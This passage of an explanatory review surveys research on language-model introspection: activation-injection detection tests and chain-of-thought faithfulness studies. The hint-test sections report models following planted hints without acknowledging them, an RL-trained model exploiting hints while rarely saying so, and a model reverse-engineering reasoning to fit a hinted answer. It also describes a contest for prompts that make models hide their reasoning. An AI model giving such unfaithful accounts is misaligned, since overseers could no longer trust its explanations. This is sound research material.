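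## Is the model detecting interference, or anything unusual?

The gates and evidence carriers in Gemma help explain how an injection turns a "no" into a "yes", but not what the "yes" is a response to. An injection may simply push the model towards "yes", whatever the question. The model may respond to anything unusual, including an odd prompt. Or it may represent the fact that its own state has changed, which is what the question asks about. Lindsey's injection and control trials can't separate these explanations, because all three predict the same answers. Other kinds of trial can:

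| Trial | Injection pushes towards "yes" | The model detects anything unusual | The model detects changes to its own state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection, with a question about injected thoughts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Injection, with an unrelated question whose answer is no | Yes | No | No |
| No injection, but a prompt that pushes a concept, with a question about injected thoughts | No | Yes | No |

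More than one explanation can be true of the same model. It might detect something unusual in some trials and merely become more likely to answer "yes" in others.

### Does injection push the model towards "yes"?

Suppose a model is asked whether it detects an injection, and it gives "no" a probability of 99%. If an injection partly scrambles the model's calculation, that probability can hardly rise, so it will usually fall, making "yes" more likely. The model then seems to detect the injection, even though the injection has only disrupted its calculation.

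Victor Godet, a physicist at the French research organization CNRS, found this pattern in Mistral 22B. In *Introspection or confusion?*, he varied the layer and strength of the injection and compared answers to the question about injected thoughts with answers to a control question. Both sets of answers showed the same shift towards "yes". He saw the same effect in smaller Qwen and Llama models, some with a billion parameters or fewer, and attributed it mainly to noise. The Llama 3.1 8B results of Hahami and colleagues, described earlier, are consistent with this finding.

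Larger models do better on this control. Lindsey asked Claude unrelated questions that it would normally answer "no", and found that injections did not produce a general bias towards "yes". Lederman and Mahowald repeated the control on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 20 questions, such as whether penguins live at the North Pole and whether the model is human. They used the ten concepts each model detected best and ran 15,000 injection trials per model.

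Nearly all the "no" answers stayed "no" under injection. Llama's main exception was the question of whether snakes have eyelids, which it answered "yes" in 11.2% of injection trials. Qwen's was whether it had a special interest in fruits, which it answered "yes" in 22.7%. The fruit result is reminiscent of Qwen's habit of naming "apple". Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that injections in Gemma 3 27B never changed a correct "no" to "yes" on 100 factual questions.

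Two of Qwen's answers moved in the opposite direction. Without an injection, it said yes when asked whether household fires can destroy diamonds and whether it could remember previous conversations. With injections, it said yes only 51.5% and 54.0% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald asked each question only once without an injection, so this is weak evidence, but it looks more like confusion than a push towards "yes". Qwen's firmest "no" answers stayed "no" with injections. Its "no" to the question about injected thoughts may be less firm than its "no" about penguins, and so easier for confusion to change.

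#### False questions with the same setup

The question about injected thoughts also differs from a question about penguins because it follows a researcher's claim that they can change the model. Lederman and Mahowald therefore wrote false questions with a similar introduction. In one, the user claims they can give the model the sensation of having hands and says they will do so in half of the trials. In another, the user asks whether Donald Trump is injecting thoughts into a cow's mind.

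With no injection, Qwen always gave the right answer about the cow. With an injection at layer 30 and a strength of 6, it said yes in 16.3% of its coherent replies, and it claimed to feel hands 29% of the time. It claimed injected thoughts more often, roughly 30% to 60% of the time in these experiments, but the false claims about the cow and hands show that a push towards "yes" could explain a good part of the injected-thought claims.

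Lederman and Mahowald think the remaining difference is consistent with some real access to internal states. They point out that the model more readily accepts a claim about something an experimenter can actually do. But the difference could also arise without any such access. If an injection makes a model more likely to accept odd claims in general, the model will presumably accept the most plausible ones most often.

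#### Injections in another model

A fairer comparison uses an equally plausible false claim. Lederman and Mahowald showed Qwen a transcript in which a researcher asks another model about injected thoughts, then asked Qwen whether that model had received one. Qwen had no evidence either way. But when they injected a vector into Qwen at any of many layers, it claimed that the other model had an injected thought about as often as it claimed to have one itself.

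Qwen's claims about itself were clearly more frequent only at layers 20 to 35, with strengths of 5 and 6. Lederman and Mahowald focus on these settings when they argue that the effect is more than a bias towards "yes".

Even there, the reason for the difference is uncertain, because the prompt with the transcript was much longer than the original. When Lederman and Mahowald rewrote the longer prompt so that the model in the transcript was Qwen itself, Qwen claimed injections about as rarely as it had for the other model. Much of the difference therefore seems to be due to the prompt's length rather than which model it was about.

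Lederman and Mahowald then tried a short prompt telling Qwen that the injections would go into a second model, called Chat. Qwen claimed injections in Chat far more often than it had with the long transcript, but in many cases still significantly less often than it claimed them in itself. This is the best evidence that its answers depend on whether the question is about Qwen. But it comes from a single injection strength and an unfamiliar conversation format, and they no longer put much confidence in it.

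#### A test without "yes" or "no"

Experimenters can also avoid the bias by asking a question that can't be answered with "yes". In *Introspection via localization* (2025), Godet gave a model five short sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly", and injected a concept vector into one of them. The model's reply began with prewritten text saying that it detected an injected thought in one of the sentences, and the model had to fill in the sentence's number.

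Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Godet injected each vector into all five sentences in turn, so a vector that always favored the answer "3" would be wrong four times out of five. Most models with about a billion parameters or more did better than chance, and accuracy rose with size. Gemma 3 27B reached 98% with injections at layer 18 of 62, although this is based on only 50 predictions.

Godet wrote that he had not expected such small models to succeed. He now suspects that they have the information but are unwilling to report it when asked directly. His result rules out a push towards "yes" as an explanation for these answers. It doesn't show that the models would have detected anything on their own, because when the user asked whether there was an injected thought, the prewritten text had already answered yes for them.

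It also leaves open what the models detected. In the comments on *Introspection via localization*, Godet reported that accuracy fell to chance when he asked which sentence the model preferred, so the injection doesn't simply mark a sentence as the answer to every question. But a commenter found that asking Qwen 2.5 14B which sentence was abstract worked at least as well as asking about the injected thought. Godet had made his vectors from pairs such as "dog" and "animal", so adding one could make a sentence seem more abstract. The model could then find the altered sentence by its apparent meaning.

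Another way to reduce the bias is to remove the vector before asking the question, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. In reply to *Introspection or entropy?*, a post that raises similar doubts about open models, they argue that neither a general bias nor uncertainty can plausibly explain how the model then picks the right concept from a list. That seems right, although the earlier doubt about lingering traces of the concept remains.

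### Can an odd prompt have the same effect as an injection?

If a model detects anything unusual, a strange prompt should also lead it to report an injected thought. Singh and colleagues tested this in what they call the gaslight condition. They left the activations unchanged and began the user's message with 20 sentences that push the model towards a concept. For sushi, for example, the sentences tell the model that it is obsessed with sushi, that sushi is life, and that it must mention sushi in every response. The usual explanation of injected thoughts comes after these sentences.

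They tested five open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on 32 concepts. In injection trials, they added the vector while the model processed the question "Trial 1: What do you detect?" For Gemma, they kept adding it during the reply. The models answered with a number, so the first token was enough to score each answer.

#### With two options

At first, the models could only choose between an injected thought and no injected thought. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B behaved much like Claude in Lindsey's experiment, with few false claims in control trials and a fair number of detections. But they also claimed injections in gaslight trials. The results for three other models show how much the pattern varies:

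| Model | Claims an injection in control trials | In injection trials | In gaslight trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

Gemma never reported an injection in ordinary control trials, but it did in almost half of the gaslight trials. A false-positive rate of zero on ordinary prompts is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would raise a false alarm on strange ones. This would matter for the alarm considered earlier, because users write strange prompts far more often than anyone alters a model's activations.

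Gemma's low detection rate is partly due to the setup. Macar and colleagues found that Gemma detected about 38% of injections at layer 37. Singh and colleagues got their best result at layer 8, so they did not compare gaslight prompts with the kind of injection that Gemma detects best.

The two-option version is also somewhat unfair. If someone has just told a model 20 times to think about sushi, "you injected a thought" may be the closer of the two answers. A model could choose it even if it had correctly traced the thought to the prompt.

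#### With three options

Singh and colleagues therefore added a third option, that the researcher had manipulated the prompt. They told the models that each kind of trial would occur a third of the time. With one of the two wordings they tried, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows:

| Actual trial | Answers "control" | Answers "injection" | Answers "prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
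| Injection | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Gaslight | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

After an injection, the model attributed the anomaly to the prompt almost as often as it reported an injection. With the other wording, it performed near chance and favored the injection answer. Qwen3 32B mostly answered "control", and Gemma also failed to tell the two interventions apart. Singh and colleagues found no wording that let a model both reproduce Lindsey's result and reliably distinguish injections from prompt manipulation.

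The table shows some ability to distinguish them. With equal numbers of each kind of trial, about 58% of Llama's "injection" answers would be correct, compared with 33% for random guesses. But much of this comes from how often the model notices that anything has happened. When it reported either kind of intervention, it answered "injection" 52% of the time after an injection and 38% after a gaslight prompt. The rates also varied widely between concepts.

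Singh and colleagues conclude that a general sensitivity to irregularity could explain the models' success with two options. They don't conclude that the models lack introspection, and they think training could probably teach a model to distinguish the two interventions.

#### What the failure may mean

Some of the errors have little to do with self-knowledge. To recognize a gaslight trial, a model only has to read the prompt, which tells it to talk about sushi. Llama still answered "prompt manipulation" in only 27.7% of these trials, barely more than the 22.3% in control trials. It may have misunderstood what counts as manipulation, or had trouble choosing among three options in a single token. Because it often failed to classify an instruction in its prompt, its answers are limited evidence about whether it can recognize a change that isn't in the prompt.

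The layer where a concept is injected may matter too. Injections worked best for Singh and colleagues between layers 2 and 8, even in models with dozens of layers. At layer 2, a model has done little more than turn the words into numbers, so adding a concept there may resemble changing the text itself. Lindsey's best results came from about two-thirds of the way through Claude, where an injection might be easier to tell apart from text. Singh and colleagues could not run the gaslight test on the Claude model that Lindsey used because its activations are not accessible outside Anthropic.

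### Do models confuse injected thoughts with what they read or see?

Lindsey had already tested whether models can keep an injected concept separate from text. He injected a concept into the tokens of an unrelated sentence. The Claude models could copy the sentence and also report the concept as a thought. All of them did much better than chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best.

This shows that the injection doesn't simply overwrite the text or become part of what the model reads. But Lindsey's task is easier than the gaslight test in one respect. The sentence and the concept have different content, so the model can give one as the text and the other as the thought without knowing how either got there. In the gaslight test, the same concept may come from the prompt or from an injection, and the model has to say which. The vector may also simply steer the model towards the right word when it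 names the thought.

The earlier image experiment by Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues raises a similar question, because the models had to report both what they saw and any injected thought. Psychologists use the term "reality monitoring" for the ability to tell perceived content from internally generated content. The prompt stated that injected thoughts were separate from the image.

Gemma 3 27B, the only one of the six models tested that was good at naming injected concepts, often confused them with what was in the image. When the image was plain gray, it reported seeing the injected concept in 22.7% of trials. That rate was zero at half the injection strength and 51% at twice the strength. When the image showed another object, Gemma usually named the object correctly but detected only 15.3% of injections, down from 44.7% with the gray image.

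#### Injecting a concept into the image

The most informative trials altered the activations at the image's own positions. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues made visual concept vectors from pictures and added them there, and compared the effect with that of random vectors. These are results for Gemma with a gray image:

| Alteration | Reports the concept as seen | Reports an injection |
|---|---|---|
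| Concept vector added to the answer | 22.7% | 44.7% |
| Visual concept vector added to the image | 46.7% | 0.0% |
| Random vector added to the image | 0.0% | 46.0% |

All three rows involve altered activations. Gemma reported no injections when the alteration made sense as a picture of something, but reported many when it was meaningless. The random vector was four times as strong, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, the results suggest that Gemma's reports depend on whether the altered content fits the context, not just on whether someone altered its activations.

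The same confusion affects ordinary image descriptions. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues took 108 photographs, chose an object that was absent from each, and added that object's visual vector to the image positions. Gemma mentioned the absent object in 87% of its captions with the vector added and in none without it. The prompt did not mention injected thoughts, so the model had no particular reason to look for them, but it also had no reason to describe an absent object.

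#### False reports without an injection

Models can also report injected thoughts when nothing unusual has happened. With a reworded prompt, Gemma claimed an injection on 93% of ordinary pictures of single objects. It named "temptation" for an apple and "loyalty" for a dog. With the original prompt, InternVL3.5-8B made the same kind of error on 150 of 151 such pictures. A general sensitivity to anomalies doesn't explain these answers, because the pictures were ordinary. The models seem to have taken "thought" to mean an association with the picture.

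The order of the questions also mattered. Gemma no longer correctly reported any injected concepts when it had to say whether there was an injection before it said what it saw. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues then added a second vector, at a later layer, that favored a "yes" to the injection question. With this vector, Gemma reported an injection in 80% of trials and correctly named the concept as a thought in 38.7%, so the information about the concept had been available even though Gemma had not reported it under that prompt. But with the original order of questions, the same vector raised the false alarm rate to 83%.

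### Does a correct report show that the model represents its own state?

Even a model that could always tell injections from odd prompts and pictures might not represent the fact that someone had altered its state. A correct "yes" could fall short because it doesn't depend on the altered state in the right way, or because it depends on that state but the model doesn't represent the state as its own.

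#### Causal bypassing

The first possibility is the causal bypassing that Morris and Plunkett describe in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. Suppose researchers train a model to take risks, and it then says it likes risks. The report is correct, but the training may have taught the model the behavior and the description separately, in which case the description would not depend on the behavior.

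Morris and Plunkett originally argued that detecting an injection avoids this problem, although naming the concept does not. A vector made from text in capital letters is unrelated to the idea of receiving an injection, so they thought it could produce a "yes" only through the altered state.

A commenter objected that an injected concept might make a model say "yes" when asked whether it detects anything, because this lets it bring up the concept next. The commenter compared the model to a playwright who has bet $1,000 that they can work the word "aardvark" into a play. In one scene, a scientist stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether the patient feels anything. The playwright, who sees no aardvark, has the patient say yes only to set up a description of one.

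Morris and Plunkett later acknowledged in a note added to their post that detection might not avoid the problem. Lindsey responded with the second prompt described earlier, which let Claude talk about any concept if it detected nothing. Claude's results were similar with that prompt, which makes it less likely that Claude says "yes" in order to bring up the concept. The results do not exclude that motive, because "yes" may still be the more natural way to bring it up.

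The discussion under the post also includes a proposal for a stricter test, in which the user tells the model that they sometimes inject thoughts about, for example, trumpets, but then injects bread. If the injection only makes the model more likely to mention bread, that bias should now push it toward answering "no". A "yes" would therefore be good evidence of detection, but a "no" would be harder to interpret because it could reasonably mean that the model detects no thought about trumpets.

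#### A rule that detects tampering without self-knowledge

Singh and colleagues raise a further objection, which applies even if the "yes" does depend on the altered state. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the norm of a model's internal state passes a threshold. The norm is the overall size of a list of numbers:

‖h‖ = √(h₁² + h₂² + h₃² + …)

In the toy example at the start, injecting "bread" changed the residual stream from (0.5, 2, 1) to (4.5, 2, −1), which raised its norm from about 2.3 to about 5.0. With a threshold of 4, the rule prints its message after the injection and not before. The message is accurate, depends on the internal state and could not come from the text, even though the rule is no more self-aware than a smoke alarm.

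Singh and colleagues hold that introspection in the strong sense also requires second-order computation. The model must represent something about one of its other states, such as "my normal representation was manipulated", and its report must come from that representation. They compare this to reflection, a feature of some programming languages. A reflective program uses the values in its memory, as any program does, but it can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. Every language model uses its activations, but that alone doesn't show that it has anything like such descriptions.

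Real models don't follow a rule as simple as the threshold. In the gray-image experiment, Gemma 3 27B detected 44.7% of injected concepts but none of the random vectors of the same relative strength. Claude also reported concept vectors far more readily than random ones. But a rule that responds to certain directions as well as size also wouldn't have to represent the model's own state. The gates and evidence carriers in Gemma could be a complicated version of such a rule. Singh and colleagues cite the research on these components as a first step towards the evidence they want.

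#### What better evidence would look like

Singh and colleagues admit they have no direct test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another. They suggest three kinds of evidence that would help.

A representation of "my processing is abnormal" should respond to different kinds of abnormality. The evidence so far is not encouraging, since the models that Rivera and Africa trained to detect injections often missed vectors produced by other methods.

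The rest of the model should also use the representation as information about its own processing, for example by becoming more cautious. Singh and colleagues explain why with an example from the philosopher William Ramsey. A strip made of two metals bends as the temperature changes, but there is little point in saying that it represents the temperature unless something uses it for that purpose. Rivera and Africa's models could report an injection and still give the wrong answer it pushed them towards, so they did little to protect themselves with what they detected. But nobody trained them to use this information, and other models might use it more.

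Finally, experimenters should separate the alteration from whatever cue the model may be using. For the threshold rule, they could find an unusual text that produces the state (3, 4, 0), which has a norm of 5 without any interference. They could also change the original state to (2, 0.5, 1), which has the same norm. The rule would give a false alarm in the first case and fail to detect the tampering in the second. A model that got both right would not be relying on the norm, though it might be using some other cue.

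The disagreement is partly about what should count as introspection. Lindsey allows that a model's internal recognition may cover only one property of a thought, such as being unusual in context. Lederman and Mahowald likewise count detecting an unidentified anomaly as introspection. Singh and colleagues accept that some models respond to injections, but want evidence that the response is about the model's own state and not just caused by it. The gaslight test alone could not provide that evidence. Singh and colleagues point out that a model could pass it by learning the typical signs of an injection, or fail it despite representing the content of its own states, if it did not know where that content came from.

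## How accurately do models describe the steps of their ordinary reasoning?

Claude 3.5 Haiku can add 36 and 59 correctly. When asked how, it describes the method children learn at school, but researchers who traced the calculation found that it used a different one.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude works on the sum along two paths at once:

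- One path estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92.
- The other path finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Lindsey and colleagues compare this feature to an entry in a memorized addition table.

The two results together pick out 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

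The user then asked Claude to explain briefly how it got the answer. Claude replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer "95" in this conversation and found the same features as before, so Claude had not switched to the school method it had described.

| Claude's explanation | What the tracing found |
|---|---|
| It added 6 and 9 to get 15 | Partly supported: one path combines the endings 6 and 9 to get an ending of 5 |
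| It carried the 1 | No such step |
| It added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9 | No such step |
| It does not mention an estimate | One path estimates that the sum is near 92 |

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classifies this case as an incomplete explanation, "lossy, not false". That seems too generous, because Claude not only left out the estimate but also claimed to have carried a 1, which is false if the tracing is right.

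### How reliable is the tracing?

Lindsey and colleagues trained a transcoder with 30 million features to stand in for Claude's MLPs. They used it to draw an attribution graph, which shows how features influence one another as the model produces an answer. They then removed the weak connections and grouped similar features by hand. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe the full method in *Circuit Tracing*.

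The graph describes the stand-in, so Lindsey and colleagues tested some of its predictions by changing features in Claude itself. The feature for the endings 6 and 9 was also active when Claude had to predict the year of publication in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. When they replaced that feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

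The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graphs captured a small part of what the model was doing. Not finding a carrying step is therefore weaker evidence than finding an estimate. The case also involves only one explanation from one model, released in October 2024, so it can't show how often such explanations are wrong.

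*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found the same kinds of addition features in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shows that the calculation is not unique to Claude. The study examined the model's own neurons, so its result does not depend on a transcoder.

Checking many explanations this way would require automation, which does not yet work well for arithmetic. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) used language models to label and group the features in graphs of about 200 addition problems. Most of the groups had names such as "digit tokens" or "plus sign", and almost none were named after a step in the calculation. The groups still scored well on the study's measures of label quality.

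### Explanations written before and after an answer

Claude explained its addition after it had answered, so the explanation could not have affected the answer. A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes before it answers, and the model can use it to store intermediate results. Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought.

A chain of thought can therefore help a model produce an answer without accurately describing how the model got there. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, then uses 13 in the next step without comment. The final answer is right, but the written steps do not lead to it, so some other calculation must have supplied the 13.

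Barez and colleagues hold that a chain of thought explains an answer only if the answer depends on its steps and those steps include every important cause. They do not require it to describe every internal calculation. They also expect the reasoning to be sound, though less strictly, because the model may really have reasoned badly.

Lindsey and colleagues traced a case that fails this standard. According to Barez and colleagues, a model received a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote that a cosine was 0.8, then derived 4. The tracing showed that the model had worked backwards from the hint and chosen 0.8 because it would lead to 4.

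### Do models mention hints that change their answers?

Researchers can test many more chains of thought by planting hints, as Macar and colleagues did with Gemma. They ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether it mentions the hint.

In an influential 2025 test of this kind, Chen and colleagues added six types of hint to questions from MMLU and GPQA. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning that led models to exploit hints more, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

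Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, including several from late 2025 and early 2026. He used 498 questions, and his hints always pointed to a wrong answer. His main measure is

acknowledgment rate = influenced answers that acknowledge the hint / all influenced answers

Text hints influenced 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of them (69.7%). The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a weak predictor of it.

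Young scored the same answers in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a program counted any telltale phrase as an acknowledgment of the hint, and a panel of three models judged the answers where it found none.

| What the hint claims | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
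| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorized access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The results for the professor hint probably differ because many models mentioned the professor without giving the professor's opinion as a reason for their answer. Whether that counts as accurate depends on how much the researcher expects the model to disclose.

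How often a model acknowledges hints may also depend on how the hints are worded and how its answers are scored. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of Young's hints, almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues reported. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge accepted more answers as acknowledgments, and that the model may have changed since the earlier test.

#### The reasoning and the final answer

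Young also searched the models' reasoning and final answers separately for keywords. About 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers. The gap was largest in models such as GPT-OSS-120B, which mentioned the hint in 93.0% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers.

Young interprets this as models suppressing what they had recognized. But a final answer is usually a short summary that omits most of the reasoning, so the gap alone does not show that models omit hints in particular. Either way, a user who sees only the answer does not learn about the hint.

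Models can also fail to disclose a cause that appears in their own reasoning. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted text into a model's reasoning that gave a reason to leave something out of the answer, then checked whether the model would disclose the influence. One inserted text was an instruction to avoid Einstein because the model hated humans, and another gave a milder reason.

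#### Is an omission the same as a false explanation?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests confuse incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. A model's calculation involves many components at once, and no short text could describe them all. In some of the models they tested, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures.

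They also found that models mentioned hints much more often when given room to write more, up to 90% of the time in some settings. Lack of room may be one reason for the low rates in earlier tests, but it is probably not the only one. Young reports that in Chen and colleagues' study, the chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it.

Zaman and Srivastava also find that a hint can act through the written reasoning even when the reasoning never mentions it. For example, a hint towards answer B might lead a model to write only arguments for B, which might then lead it to choose B. The written steps help produce the answer, but a reader would not learn why the model considered only one side, which they would need to know to judge the answer. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem, but they consider any notable rate of omission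 a serious risk.

### When a model needs to write down its reasoning

A model can follow the hint "the answer is A" without mentioning it. But if a hint is too complicated to use without written work, the work should appear in the chain of thought. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested this idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025).

METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B difficult math problems with whole numbers as answers, which are much harder to guess than multiple-choice answers. METR kept only problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts without a clue. If the model then solved one with a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue.

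The 131 clues ranged from simple to complex. In one, a note in a program's records gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The phrase has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056. METR measured how hard each clue was by checking how often the model could work it out without writing any reasoning.

METR examined 21,272 replies in which the models needed written reasoning to use the clue. Only three plausibly failed to show the main steps of that reasoning or mention the clue. A model would meet this standard by showing its calculation, even if it claimed that it had dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2 and adding 7. Most hint tests are stricter and require the model to admit that it used the clue. The models did not do this reliably, even with complex clues.

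METR also asked another model, OpenAI's o3, to judge from the problem and the reply whether the first model had used a clue. o3 was right about 99.3% of the replies where the model had used one and 96.2% of those where it had not. It did almost as well when the clue was so simple that the first model could use it without writing anything about it, probably because a reply that reaches the answer to a very hard problem without solving it looks suspicious. A chain of thought can therefore reveal what a model did even when the model's description of what it did is false.

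These rates may be higher than in ordinary use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR wrote an unusual prompt that made the models use them. That prompt may also have led the models to mention the clues more often. METR held a contest for prompts that would make models hide their reasoning, and its conclusions still held under modest pressure to do so.

Later work supports the distinction between simple and complex hints. In a 2026 replication of a study by Emmons and colleagues, Dhoot tested 11 models from six families. The models often followed simple hints without acknowledging them, but when the hints required computation, they did so at close to the baseline rate.

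This is reassuring for long calculations and plans, which models can't complete without writing down intermediate steps, but not for sums like 36 + 59, which Claude can answer without writing any.

### What can a transcript show about an explanation?

When models explain an answer they have already given, they can fail almost every time to mention something that caused it. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gave small open-weight models multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. In three models, this sentence raised the rate of choosing that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points, from about 22%. When he asked the models why they had chosen it, three of the four attributed their answer to the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

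In 100 such questions, then, the sentence changed roughly 65 answers, while most of the models credited it at most twice. The explanations are clearly poor accounts of why the models answered as they did. But Eftekharizadeh points out that they leave two possibilities open:

- The model produced its explanation without using any information about the expert's opinion.
- The model used that information to produce the explanation but did not mention it.

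Both can result in exactly the same text, so researchers have to examine the model's activations to tell them apart.

Even then, researchers can easily find evidence that looks better than it is. In one model, Eftekharizadeh found a direction in the activations that predicted very accurately which answer the expert had supposedly chosen. Changing the activations along this direction also affected the model's explanation more than changing them along a comparable random direction did. These results seem to show that the model used the expert's opinion in its explanation.

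He then repeated the procedure with the expert's answers shuffled, so that the new direction could not represent the expert's real choice. The new direction still produced 61% to 76% of the original effect, so most of that effect did not depend on what the expert had said.

None of Eftekharizadeh's methods showed that the three main models used the expert's opinion in their explanations. The fourth model passed one test, but the changes he compared in that test differed in size, so the result is hard to interpret. He concludes that the question remains open because the models could have used the information in a way his tests did not cover.

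A transcript that does mention the cause has a similar weakness. The expert's opinion is in the prompt, so anyone who reads the prompt could guess that the opinion influenced the answer. A model that says "I relied on the expert" may be making the same guess.

### Do reports change when only the wording changes?

Hint tests introduce a cause and check whether the model mentions it. Other tests change something that should make no difference and check whether the model's report stays the same. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) did this with reports about a model's current state, so its results are only indirect evidence of how accurately models describe their reasoning steps.

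Szeider had GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 submit data to a system that rejected every attempt, with a new reason each time. With every action, the models had to describe their state and rate how unpleasant it was, from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

In some runs, the models could use a tool that supposedly cleared their internal caches and returned them to a neutral state. In others, they had one that supposedly checked the system's status. Both tools only returned a message, and the task remained impossible.

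| Model | Change in rating after the "reset" tool | Change in rating after the "status" tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 |

Claude Opus 4.5, for example, went from "frustrated" (rating 5) to "cautiously optimistic" (rating 3). The tool's description was enough to produce the change. When Szeider kept the description but made the tool's reply neutral, ratings fell by an average of 1.29 points, compared with 1.17 in the original version.

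He also told the models to ignore such language and base their ratings only on whether their submissions were succeeding. Gemini and Grok still gave lower ratings after using the reset tool. Claude stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a clear result.

Models chose when to use the tools, so some of the drop could be because they used the reset tool when their ratings were unusually high and likely to fall anyway. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because ratings fell less after the status tool, although Claude used that tool only ten times.

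The ratings do not track progress on the task, but they may be accurate reports of something else. Szeider compares the reset tool to a sugar pill, which can reduce a patient's pain because the patient expects it to, in which case the patient's report of less pain is true. Similarly, the tool's description may have changed the models' internal states, and the models may have reported that change correctly. To test this, researchers would need a measure of those states that does not rely on the models' reports.

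### Agreement with an independently established process

All these studies compare what a model says with something researchers know by other means, but they differ in how much the researchers know. Planting a hint lets researchers identify one cause of an answer, but not the steps from the hint to the answer. In Szeider's experiment, researchers know only that the task never changed. Tracing comes closest to establishing the steps, but researchers have done it for very few explanations.

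Even complete agreement between a model's explanation and its calculation would not show that the explanation came from the calculation. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) found a carry for each digit in 29 models, and changing only the relevant carry changed exactly the digit it should affect. "I carried the 1" would be a true description of those models, whether or not it came from their calculation.

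The claim that models add by carrying digits may be false for many larger models. *MIB* (2025) describes a search for the carry inside a Llama model that seemed to succeed at first. But in the examples used for the search, the carry always changed together with the tens digit of the answer. When the researchers used random examples that separated the two, the search failed completely.

If Claude had carried the one when it added 36 and 59, its explanation would have been accurate, but not necessarily based on how it did the calculation. A better test would make the same model add by different methods and check whether its explanation changed with the method.

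## What can models report correctly about their ordinary processing?

Models are often more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones, and models trained to weigh a decision's factors in a particular way can later report those weights fairly accurately. But it is hard to tell where correct reports come from, because a model can describe itself accurately without observing anything about itself if the question reveals the answer or the model has learned the answer as a fact.

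### Is a model more confident when it is right?

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. It reports confidence in 56 of its 70 right answers (80%) and 12 of its 30 wrong ones (40%). These reports are useful because the model is right 82% of the time when it reports confidence (56 of 68) and only 44% of the time when it doesn't (14 of 32).

An overconfident model might also get 70% of its answers right, but be confident in 95% of both its right and its wrong answers. Its confident answers would be right 70% of the time, and so would its other answers, so its confidence wouldn't help a user tell which answers are right.

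The difference between these two models is metacognitive sensitivity in the strict sense. The formula used earlier for detecting injections also works here, with right and wrong answers in place of injection and control trials:

sensitivity = z(share of right answers given confidently) − z(share of wrong answers given confidently)

For the first model, this is 0.84 − (−0.25), or about 1.1. For the overconfident model, it is 0.

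Sensitivity differs from calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. A model that gives 70% confidence for every answer is perfectly calibrated if 70% of its answers are right, but it has no sensitivity. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports good calibration when models assign scores to multiple-choice answers. When models have to state their confidence in words, they are mostly overconfident.

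#### Allowing for the difficulty of the task

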